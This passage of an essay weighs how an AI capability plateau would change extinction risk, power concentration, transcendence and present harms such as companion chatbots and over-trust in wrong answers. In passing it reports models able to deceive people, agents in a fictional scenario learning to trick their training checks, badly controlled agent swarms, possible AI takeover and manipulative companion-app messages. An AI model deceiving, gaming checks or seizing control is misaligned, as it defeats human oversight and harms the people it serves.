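The table applies this to the risk of existential catastrophe over 50 years, using only illustrative probabilities. It assumes that existing systems carry a 0.05% risk each year during a plateau. It also assumes that a twenty-year plateau changes nothing else, so the risk afterwards is 14%, the average for the two scenarios without a plateau.

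| Scenario | Probability | Risk if it happens | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid takeoff | 30% | 20% | 6.0% |
| Steady progress | 45% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Twenty-year plateau, then progress resumes | 15% | 14.9% | 2.2% |
| Permanent plateau | 10% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| **All scenarios** | **100%** | | **13.0%** |

The permanent plateau cuts the extinction risk from 14% to 2.5%, a drop of more than four fifths. The temporary plateau raises it slightly, to 14.9%, because people face twenty more years of danger from existing systems and then the same danger from stronger ones. The risk during those twenty years is only 1%, so the world would feel much safer than it really was.

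If people used the twenty years to halve the later risk, the total for that scenario would drop to 7.9%. If developers instead used the same twenty years to stockpile chips and ideas and then released them all at once, the later risk might be 20%, as in a rapid takeoff, and the total would be 20.8%.

### What could people do with the time?

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He also argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not study those behaviors. Present models show them. If this is right, a plateau at today's level would reduce the risk much more than one three years earlier would have.

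Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. A twenty-year plateau might be long enough on both Lifland's view and Amodei's, but a two-year plateau would be enough only on Amodei's. Even after spending twenty years making today's agents safe, researchers could be unprepared for stronger systems, because the methods that work now may fail on them.

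The delays now under discussion would give safety researchers far less time than a technical plateau, though nobody can arrange a plateau. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, if kept in place throughout a takeoff, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland also estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

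### Which dangers remain when capability is fixed?

The answer for a permanent plateau depends heavily on the invented 0.05% yearly risk from existing systems. If that yearly risk were 0.5%, the total would reach 22% over 50 years, more than in either scenario without a plateau. If it started at 0.05% and shrank by a twentieth each year, the total would never exceed about 1%, however long the plateau lasted.

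A plateau would give defenders a great advantage, because they would keep fixing weaknesses while the best attack tools stopped improving. But those tools would spread as the cost of running them kept falling.

Cyberattack is the best documented danger, though none of the events described here came close to threatening human survival. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that most of the important hacks in a wave during autumn 2026 were the work of security testers and had caused no major damage by late October, but warns that this luck would not last. A week later Mowshowitz reported that hackers had taken billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In December eight large technology companies and the US government called for a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). A plateau would help organisations by giving them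 more time to replace their encryption.

Biological misuse is a more plausible route to mass death, because an outbreak can keep spreading after the attack and a software update can't stop it. AI could reduce the expertise an attacker needs, and a plateau would not take that help away. How much present systems help is disputed, and a group would still need materials, skill and the wish to kill on that scale. Misuse of existing AI is much more likely to kill millions of people than to kill everyone, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that their argument also applies to catastrophes of that smaller size.

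AI agents that people fail to control would also remain. Amodei warns that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with faults similar to those in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A plateau would remove most of that danger, which depends on further progress, but it would not fix the agents already in use. Companies would probably give those agents more responsibility every year as they became cheaper and more familiar.

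### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Extinction arguments usually describe a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. A plateau below the capability needed for a decisive event would prevent one, but it might do little to reduce accumulative risk, which requires widespread use of AI but not superintelligence.

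Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has weakened trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices full of security flaws give attackers a way into national infrastructure. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

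The mechanism depends on whether damage outpaces repair. Imagine a society with 100 points of resilience that loses three a year to AI-related disruption and regains two. It would survive a 60-point shock in the first year but not after 40 years, even if AI had not improved. If it regained three points a year, the danger would not grow.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can become global, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered. Accumulating harm therefore seems more likely to make other catastrophes worse than to cause extinction on its own.

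Accumulative risk is also difficult to measure. Kasirzadeh thinks its complexity is a reason to monitor many sectors and share the results, much as financial regulators watch for risks that spread between banks. Decisive risk, such as a takeover by superintelligence, calls for central control over the most advanced AI. A government that prepared only for decisive risk would have little of the monitoring it needed in a long plateau.

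### Is the intelligence explosion the wrong question?

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published in November, Smith (2026) observes that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco and on technology blogs is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. Smith had published Naam's case against an imminent explosion and knew the evidence on both sides, but had become increasingly sceptical that these were the right questions to discuss.

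The dangers of existing systems strongly support this view. A bank facing AI-assisted hackers has the same problem whether or not research returns are high enough to make AI progress self-accelerating. Slow progress could also eventually produce AI as powerful as an intelligence explosion would. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about its speed and scale. Someone can reject the predicted speed and still expect AI to become extremely powerful, which is all the first premise requires.

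The best reply is that an intelligence explosion could remove the people who would notice and correct mistakes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that an explosion is close, has argued that human involvement in AI research is a useful bottleneck because it gives people chances to intervene. AI that built its successors with no human involvement could remove those chances. He therefore considers this fully closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power or superintelligence itself.

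Speed also affects how much warning people get. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the case for a slow takeoff, which is that a slightly weaker version of any remarkable technology usually comes first. Weaker versions can fail in ways that people survive and learn from. If AI progress became ten times as fast, twenty years' worth of progress at the old pace would happen in the two years it took to pass a law.

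Smith is right that governments should not wait for proof of an explosion, since much of the danger does not depend on one. But whether one happens still matters a great deal for extinction risk, because it affects how long people have to make powerful AI safe and whether they can correct their first mistakes.

### How far would urgency fall?

A plateau of two or three years should hardly make preparing for powerful AI less urgent. It would delay the danger by less time than many governments need to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. It would mainly benefit researchers who already had the staff and models to use the extra time.

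A twenty-year plateau would greatly reduce the chance of extinction in the near future and leave time for slow work such as training specialists and negotiating treaties. Total risk would fall only if that work succeeded. Planners could not safely relax when the plateau began, because they would not know its length. If progress had a 10% chance of resuming each year, the plateau would have a 59% chance of lasting five years but only a 12% chance of lasting twenty. The sensible response would be to move some effort from emergency measures to longer projects, while staying ready for progress to resume.

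A permanent plateau below the danger line would remove most of the extinction risk and most of the reason to prepare for superintelligence. Cyberattacks, biological misuse, badly controlled agents and accumulating damage would then deserve most of the effort. Some philosophers would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, but it would not call for the same urgency. But nobody could be sure that a plateau was permanent, so it would be worth having some people keep preparing for more powerful AI even after decades without progress.

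## Would a plateau prevent a singleton or transcendence?

A plateau in AI would rule out the quickest route to a singleton, a takeoff in which one company or country gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up. A singleton could still form more slowly, because ownership of chips, mass surveillance and dependence on a few suppliers can concentrate power even if AI never improves again. A plateau would probably delay transcendence rather than prevent it, since parts of it could arrive through biology and neuroscience. People disagree about whether a permanent delay would be a catastrophe, mostly because they hold different values.

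### What counts as a singleton?

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and used it for a world order with a single agency at the top. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The United Nations can do neither, so it is not a singleton.

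A singleton could be a dictatorship, a dominant AI or a democratic world republic. It could even be a moral code, if enough people followed it, favoured others who followed it, and could tell who did not. A singleton could also contain as much variety as a liberal democracy. Bostrom groups these different arrangements under one name because all of them could solve global coordination problems.

A good singleton could end arms races and stop the first state with superintelligence from seizing most of the world's resources, but a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation at once. At present, a badly governed state tends to fall behind its competitors, its people can leave, and its reformers can point to a better-run neighbour. These corrections would disappear under a single world authority, which might last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

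Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. One reason is that human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. This trend doesn't show when a singleton would form, so it gives little guidance about the next twenty years.

### Why does a lead matter more in a takeoff?

An agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop others from catching up, and Bostrom considers a singleton a plausible result. The value of a given lead depends on the speed of progress.

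Suppose two companies follow the same path, one six months behind the other. At the old pace of progress, AI becomes twice as efficient every year, so the same chips do twice as much work. The table shows what the six-month lead is worth if both companies speed up.

| Pace of progress | Lead in years of progress at the old pace | Leader's advantage in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
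| Twice as fast | 1 | 2 times |
| Five times as fast | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Ten times as fast | 5 | 32 times |

At the old pace, the second company could make up the difference by using about 40% more chips. At ten times that pace, it would need 32 times as many, which it could not buy in six months. It would still be only six months behind, but during those months the leader's AI may find security flaws in the second company's systems that the second company's own AI misses. If METR is right that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 as before, six months of its progress already equaled about a year at the earlier pace.

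The six-month lag may change. Rivals can shorten it by hiring the leader's staff, stealing its models or studying the ones it releases. The leader can lengthen it by keeping its best models for its own research.

Nobody knows how large an advantage would be decisive. A company with AI 32 times as efficient as its rival's would still have no army, and a country with such AI might face others with nuclear weapons. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force is costly and risky while opponents still have significant power. A six-month lead at ten times the old pace is dangerous, but it would not automatically produce a world government.

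If AI capabilities plateau, a developer six months behind the leader reaches the same ceiling six months later. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects other companies and countries to catch up if there is no intelligence explosion and developers publish how they train their best models. Without that openness, catching up would take longer, but the leader would no longer be pulling further ahead.

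### Could power still concentrate on a plateau?

Owners of equally capable models can still have unequal power. If two countries have the same AI but one has twenty times as many chips, that country can run twenty times as many copies. Falling computing costs would help the country with fewer chips on some tasks, because many jobs that are expensive today would become affordable within a few years. But in a contest, such as attacking and defending computer networks, the result depends partly on who can run more AI. Cheaper computing helps both sides, so the country with more chips keeps its advantage.

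*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners, at the expense of everyone who depends on them, particularly the European Union. The centre sees open-weight models as a way to prevent this if society builds defences against their misuse. These models are only a partial answer, because a government that downloads one no longer depends on the developer but still needs someone's chips to run it on a large scale.

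Surveillance doesn't need better AI either. A ruler who wants one informer for every 100 people in a country of 100 million has to find, pay and trust a million informers. Existing AI can read messages and transcribe calls without them, and it would keep getting cheaper during a plateau. Bostrom lists better surveillance and reliable lie detection among the technologies that could help a singleton form. Wider use of cryptography could make that harder, at least for singletons that rely on strong central control.

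The level at which AI plateaus also affects how much power ordinary people keep. Kokotajlo worries that governments will have less reason to care about citizens whose work they no longer need. If AI plateaued at its late-2026 level, governments and employers probably still could not easily replace most workers, so a general strike would remain a serious threat. If it plateaued only after matching top experts in every profession, that threat would be much weaker.

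### Speed and concentration in the five scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, each with two endings. It places them on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated the development of the most advanced AI is. With two axes, planners can consider slow progress with concentrated power as well as fast progress with many competitors.

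In the Plateau scenario, developers run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the automated checks used in their training. A trade war and disappointing returns dry up investment in the United States. Developers turn to smaller models that run on phones and laptops, and communities adapt open models to their own languages and needs. In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt to break through, using five times the computing power of any public model.

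In the ending called "A Bright Winter", the attempt brings only modest gains. AI shares crash and many startups close, but tens of millions of people keep using coding assistants, research tools and digital companions. Open models keep AI cheap, the slower pace gives most people time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is a familiar tool. Cybercrime rises, though large companies and essential services defend themselves well, and no AI-designed bioweapon appears.

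In "Decentralised Mayhem", the attempt succeeds. Four months later an open-weight developer, OmniAI, matches the result and releases a model with safeguards against malicious changes. A research collective breaks those safeguards by December 2027 without weakening the model, and hackers use uncensored versions to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. American authorities shut down thousands of compromised servers, causing billions in collateral damage. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

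Neither ending produces a singleton, but power becomes more concentrated in both. In the bright winter, only the largest AI companies are well placed to survive the crash. In the mayhem, small businesses have to buy protection from the companies that sell closed models, and the EU creates a cyber police force with emergency powers. The mayhem begins only after the plateau ends. By then, governments rely on open models for public services and are reluctant to restrict them, so the plateau has left governments more exposed to the next advance.

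The Big AI scenario has a darker ending for democracy, even though it has no intelligence explosion. AI agents become very useful but still need people to oversee them, and three American companies control about 85% of the world market for advanced AI. In the "Silicon Blackmail" ending, the EU tries to strengthen its data protection rules, and the companies warn they may cut back their services or leave. European employers say millions of jobs are at stake, and the EU gives way. The companies then use the same threat against American states that want to audit AI used in hiring and lending.

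In this story, the companies can veto some laws, but elections continue and the companies do not collect taxes or command armies. They have far less control than Bostrom's definition requires. A government might still find the veto very hard to remove, because the public would suffer first if the services stopped.

Özcan and colleagues wrote these stories to test policies, so they are not evidence that any of the events will happen. The Plateau timetable is already wrong, since AI was still improving quickly in late 2026. The mechanism in "Silicon Blackmail" is harder to dismiss because it requires only that customers cannot switch suppliers. On a plateau, switching should be easier if many companies offer equally good models, and harder if only a few have enough chips to serve a whole economy.

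A plateau imposed by policy might itself require a singleton, because a permanent worldwide ban on stronger AI is the sort of coordination problem that Bostrom expects a singleton to solve. Countries might manage a shorter halt without one. In the agreement Kokotajlo favours, each country regulates its own companies and the others verify the results, with no global regulator. That agreement is meant to last about a decade, and sustaining it for thousands of years would be far harder.

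### Which hopes and fears depend on superhuman AI?

Transhumanists hope that people will turn themselves into beings with much longer lives, greater intelligence and deeper well-being. In the version Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe in *Democratising Risk*, these successors could be modified biological humans, cyborgs, androids or digital simulations. Some people fear these changes because they might leave little that we would recognise as human. An AI plateau would affect some of these changes very differently from others.

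A plateau would slow the biological research needed to radically extend human life, but it wouldn't rule out success. Better AI might lead to treatments for ageing much sooner, but researchers could also find them without it. Even with better AI, confirming that a drug adds thirty years to a human life would take more than two years.

Digital minds could be AI systems with experiences or "uploads", which are human minds copied from the brain into a computer. Uploading would require extremely detailed knowledge of the brain. A plateau would deprive researchers of AI that might help them get it, but in principle people could still work it out. Bostrom describes a "transcending upload", a copied mind that someone enhances until it becomes superintelligent. If such an upload took over the world, it would be a singleton. So even a permanent plateau in AI might not prevent superhuman intelligence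 forever.

Very rapid economic growth needs better AI than exists today, but perhaps not superintelligence. Kokotajlo argues that an economy could double every year with AI that only matches top human experts, if robots can do the physical work. The number of AI workers would grow as fast as factories could make chips and robots, perhaps doubling once or twice a year.

If the AI workforce started at 1% of the size of the human workforce and doubled twice a year, it would match the human workforce after about 3.3 years and be ten times as large less than two years later. AI workers would hardly affect total output at first, but would soon produce most of it. The economy would then grow about as fast as the AI workforce. The doubling time is the weakest assumption, because chip factories, mines and power lines take years to build.

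AI frozen at its late-2026 level could not produce this kind of growth, because the tasks that only people can do would eventually hold back the whole economy.

However, society would keep changing even if AI stopped improving. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which forbids new AI systems but lets people keep using existing ones. Discussing Plan S in the podcast, Kokotajlo guessed that even a complete halt in AI progress would be followed by twenty years of change comparable to the effect of the internet. He pointed out that people have barely begun to explore what existing models can do, or what software and businesses they could build around them.

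The guess is plausible, though Kokotajlo did not support it with a calculation. The Centre for Future Generations also thinks that wide adoption of current AI could change work and culture, and finds no scenario in which business continues as usual. But an internet-sized change is far smaller than transcendence. The internet transformed shopping, news and friendship, but people still age and die much as they did before it.

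### Is permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is irredeemably bad.
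- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them.

Technological maturity means having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is physically achievable. Permanent stagnation includes a collapse without recovery, an endless cycle of collapses, and a plateau. A plateau in AI would count as permanent stagnation only if it also kept humanity from reaching maturity by any other route.

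Cremer and Kemp report numbers that help explain why a peaceful plateau is put in the same list as extinction. By one low estimate, 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Bostrom estimates 10^58 lives for a civilisation that spreads through space and runs happy simulated minds. If each life counts equally, staying on Earth would realise only one part in 10^42 of the possible total, which on this scale is barely different from extinction.

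By the same reasoning, a temporary plateau would do almost no harm. A twenty-year delay would take up only 0.000002% of a billion-year future, so someone who accepts Bostrom's view should welcome one if it made the eventual transition even slightly safer. They would have reason to fear a plateau only if it might be permanent.

Cremer and Kemp object that the classification groups a nuclear war that soon wipes out humanity with a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technical progress. They think most people would find it strange to treat these as equally bad. Grouping them does not strictly imply that they are equally bad, since a list of crimes can include both theft and murder. But anyone who also accepts the estimate of 10^58 must consider the two outcomes almost equally bad, so the objection applies to the reasoning behind the classification.

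Cremer and Kemp trace the classification to a combination of three beliefs that they consider rare. The first is transhumanism. The second is total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most well-being, however many new people that takes. The third is strong longtermism, the view that the effects of our choices on the distant future can matter more than their effects on people alive now. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

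This is an argument about who should decide, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be correct. They also have little direct evidence of what the public wants. Their main survey of the movement dates from 2007 and covers 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men. It shows who had joined, but not how many other people would like to live for 500 years.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) replies more directly by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Torres holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in the process, and calls this an equivalence view. Nobody exists afterwards to miss the future, so its absence harms no one. The view implies that people living good lives on a plateau lose nothing if posthumans never appear.

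Further-loss views also count what the world would lack after extinction. Transhumanists count the missing posthumans, so for them permanent stagnation is a serious loss. Some philosophers think extinction would be terrible because it might remove the only moral agents in the universe, but a plateau would leave those agents alive. Others care about unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. For them, an AI plateau would matter if it stopped people from finishing these projects, but much less if it only delayed them.

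Bostrom's earlier wording leaves some room for these replies. *Existential Risks*, his 2002 paper, defines a terminal risk as one that kills its victims or radically reduces their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". By that test, a plateau is a disaster for someone who longs to become posthuman but not for someone who hopes that their grandchildren will live much as they do. A civilisation that lasted a billion years would contain both kinds of people, and those who wanted to become posthuman might have no way to do so.

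Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a global dictatorship might look unshakeable and still fall. A technological stall could also end unexpectedly. H.F. wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum imagining at least 10,000 years of human life without human-level AI, but added in January 2024 that a permanent stall in technology no longer seemed realistic.

Greaves also observes that even people who do not think extinction would be enormously bad are likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. This makes a bad singleton a more urgent concern for planners than missed transcendence. Nearly everyone has reason to prevent a tyranny that could last forever, including one built with AI no better than today's, but a peaceful and free plateau is a catastrophe only to people who put enormous value on what humanity might otherwise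 become.

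## Do expectations of takeoff or plateau breed complacency about present harms?

Reading about an AI takeoff does not seem to make people worry less about the harm AI does now. It is much less clear whether talk of a takeoff takes money, staff and legislators' time away from work on present harms, because hardly anyone has measured this. Expecting a plateau has no consistent effect. Some people who expect one want stricter rules for existing AI, while others treat it as a reason to relax. A few influential people have argued that superintelligence will solve today's problems, but there is little sign that the public agrees.

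Critics often conflate these claims, although each describes a different mistake. Someone distracted by takeoff stops noticing present harms. Someone reassured by a plateau notices them but expects them to stay small. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may think the harms are serious but see no point in fixing them. Less talk of superintelligence might help a distracted person notice present harms but make a reassured person more complacent.

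### The case that takeoff is a distraction

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Lists of today's risks usually include biased decisions, misinformation, surveillance, job losses and the power of large technology companies.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the criticism in detail in their review *AI going rogue?* They searched two large databases of academic journals and narrowed 233 entries on AI and existential risk down to 81 papers. Many defined AI by comparing it with people, or by qualities such as consciousness, and gave probabilities that looked more precise than the evidence allowed. Almost none discussed who owns AI or what infrastructure it needs. Bareis and colleagues fear that such speculation already shapes policy. They cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that would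 have required companies to guard against catastrophes from models that did not yet exist.

The review is good evidence of weaknesses in these papers. But Bareis and colleagues selected papers that focused on existential risk, so the review cannot show how much other researchers were working on present harms. They note that critics seem to publish elsewhere.

A more practical argument is that time and money are limited. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers focus mostly on urgent harms because superintelligence seems remote. In July 2025, it found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. METR's work at Anthropic has since made that judgment out of date. Resources are still limited, but remoteness is no longer a good reason to put takeoff last.

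El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, lists three consequences of treating speculative risks like observed ones. Governments spend money and attention on rules for systems that do not exist. Large companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape antitrust and privacy rules. The public comes to accept present harms as the price of avoiding an apocalypse. El Louadi calls these consequences observable but does not measure them.

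Critics' claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms holds only if the alleged effect exists, the talk caused it, and it draws effort away from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) applies this test to four alleged effects, including greater investment in AI and the dominance of technology executives in policy debates. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives were already powerful in many industries, and they usually play down the risks of their products.

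Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development because of its risks, so the group has some stake in the conclusion.

### What happens when people read about doomsday?

The best direct evidence comes from three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions on one topic (existential risks, immediate harms or benefits) or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single style so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

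Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. The earlier results for what AI could cause come from February 2024, and those for the other ratings come from May. The final experiment, in June, had 4,800 participants.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Final experiment |
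|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would matter | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two results in the top row and the +0.18 remain statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of hypotheses they tested. The headlines therefore made people more worried about existential catastrophe and, in one experiment, about immediate harms too. In every group of the final experiment, people still thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

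The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The final experiment did not replicate it. The p-value from that experiment implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a true fall of 0.42 looks unlikely, at least among American participants. The final sample included no British participants, who had made up half of the May sample.

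The experiments tested one brief exposure, not years of news coverage. They also measured concern by letting participants give every risk a high rating, whereas a minister with ten officials has to divide them among problems. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, reported the result with suitable caution, quoting Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

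### Money, staff and legislative time

AI policy gives little support to the claim that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, even though existential risk was prominent in public debate at the time. Searches for AI ethics also held steady or grew, and organisations working on present harms kept receiving grants.

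This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the talk of catastrophe. California might have passed stronger laws on present harms if legislators had not spent months on SB 1047, and grants might have grown faster. A better test would be to follow a fixed group of funders and regulators and record what, if anything, they cut when they started working on catastrophic risk.

Brookings notes that policymakers paid less attention to existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit than at earlier meetings, which provides part of a natural experiment. If attention to existential risk had been the main obstacle to dealing with present harms, governments should then have done more about them. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* instead describes an American government that used investment, executive power and regulatory inaction to help companies race towards artificial general intelligence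 (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, thinks talk of existential risk encourages the race by making AI look all-powerful. If so, such talk does harm by making governments want AI sooner, an effect that a survey of public concern would not detect.

### How harm grows when capability stands still

Harm from AI can grow even if the best AI stops improving, because more people may use AI and may let it do more. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 10,000 of them each year, or 1,000 people. If the number of users rises to 50 million and better safeguards halve the risk to each, the chatbot will seriously harm 2,500 people a year.

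Giving AI more autonomy can have a larger effect. Suppose a company's AI makes 1,000 serious mistakes a year and employees catch 900, so 100 reach customers. If the company stops checking the AI's work because it seems reliable, all 1,000 will reach customers, even though the AI makes no more mistakes than before.

Misuse also gets cheaper as computing costs fall, so a fraud that costs too much to run today may be profitable in a few years. Software that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude can hurt more people without improving if it becomes cheaper and easier to find.

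Institutions respond slowly. If a study followed teenagers for three years and a law took another two, new rules would arrive five years after the study began. A product whose use grew by half each year would be 7.6 times as widespread by then.

Harm need not grow, however. Flying has become far safer since airliners stopped getting faster, even with many more passengers. Investigators had decades to study accidents in similar aircraft, and regulators could require airlines to act on the findings. A plateau in AI would also give people time to study failures and act on them, but those who assumed that the danger had stopped growing would be less likely to do so.

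*A Medium Scenario*, a fictional timeline by Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025), shows how that might happen. AI stays below superintelligence, which relieves people who feared extinction. Meanwhile, social media companies use AI to generate whatever keeps each user watching, and lonely teenagers turn to artificial friends. By summer 2027, teenagers spend 55% more time on social media than before. The story is not evidence, and its AI keeps improving for some time, so wider use causes only part of the harm. But it correctly separates the danger of superintelligence from the dangers of a popular product.

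### Companion chatbots and wrong answers

Companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or partners, are already capable enough for people to become attached to them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people respond to humanlike AI, describes users of the companion app Replika who felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs, sometimes before their own. Another analysis found harassment, verbal abuse and content related to self-harm among 35,390 conversation excerpts shared by Replika users. Researchers also found that some companion apps used manipulative messages to keep people talking after they said goodbye. One app, Flourish, did not, so the manipulation is a design choice that a regulator could forbid without waiting for better AI.

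The effect on mental health is less certain. A study of 1,131 Character.AI users found that those who used it for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or told it a lot about themselves. They might have turned to the chatbot because they were already lonely, or it might have made them lonelier. The Replika excerpts cannot show how common harmful conversations are, because users chose which conversations to share.

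The evidence is weakest for minors. Researchers worry that adolescents may become dependent on chatbots or come to expect too much of human relationships, but few studies have followed them over time. Some users say that companion chatbots relieve loneliness for a while. A government can reasonably act on manipulative design and dangerous replies now, while it funds the long-term studies needed to answer the remaining questions.

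People's willingness to accept wrong answers from AI is another harm that does not depend on better models. The same review describes three experiments, with 1,372 participants, in which Shaw and Nave let people consult an AI assistant while answering reasoning questions. Correct advice improved their scores, while incorrect advice lowered them below those of people without AI. Consulting the assistant also made participants more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer.

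The experiments show that people can follow bad AI advice without scrutinizing it enough. Researchers still dispute whether years of relying on AI weaken critical thinking. One study found that heavier AI users did worse on critical thinking, but it measured use and skill at the same time, so people with weaker skills may simply use AI more. Either way, if people trusted AI more each year while its error rate stayed the same, a plateau would not protect them from its errors.

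### Do people who expect a plateau relax?

Some of these expectations do breed complacency, including among people with power over policy. In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* that Sacks saw no sign of a takeoff, because several companies' models had similar abilities and kept overtaking one another. Sacks also called predictions of apocalyptic job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

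Employers can replace workers with AI that has stopped improving, so the absence of a takeoff is weak evidence about jobs. Sacks had a better reason to doubt job losses, since people still had to prompt the models and check their output. Lichtenberg cites a survey in which announced layoffs rose 140% in July 2025, with almost half linked to AI and "technological updates". That category is too broad to show how many jobs AI had eliminated.

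Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, also called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had disproved, according to *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*. The post criticizes officials for treating the failure of very short forecasts as a reason to plan as if AGI were decades away.

Brookings, El Louadi and the AI Now Institute had similar doubts about superintelligence but concluded that governments should do more about the AI that already exists. Expecting a plateau is therefore unlikely to cause complacency by itself. People's existing views on regulation probably matter more, since opponents can use a plateau to argue that new rules are unnecessary and supporters can argue that it gives officials time to write them.

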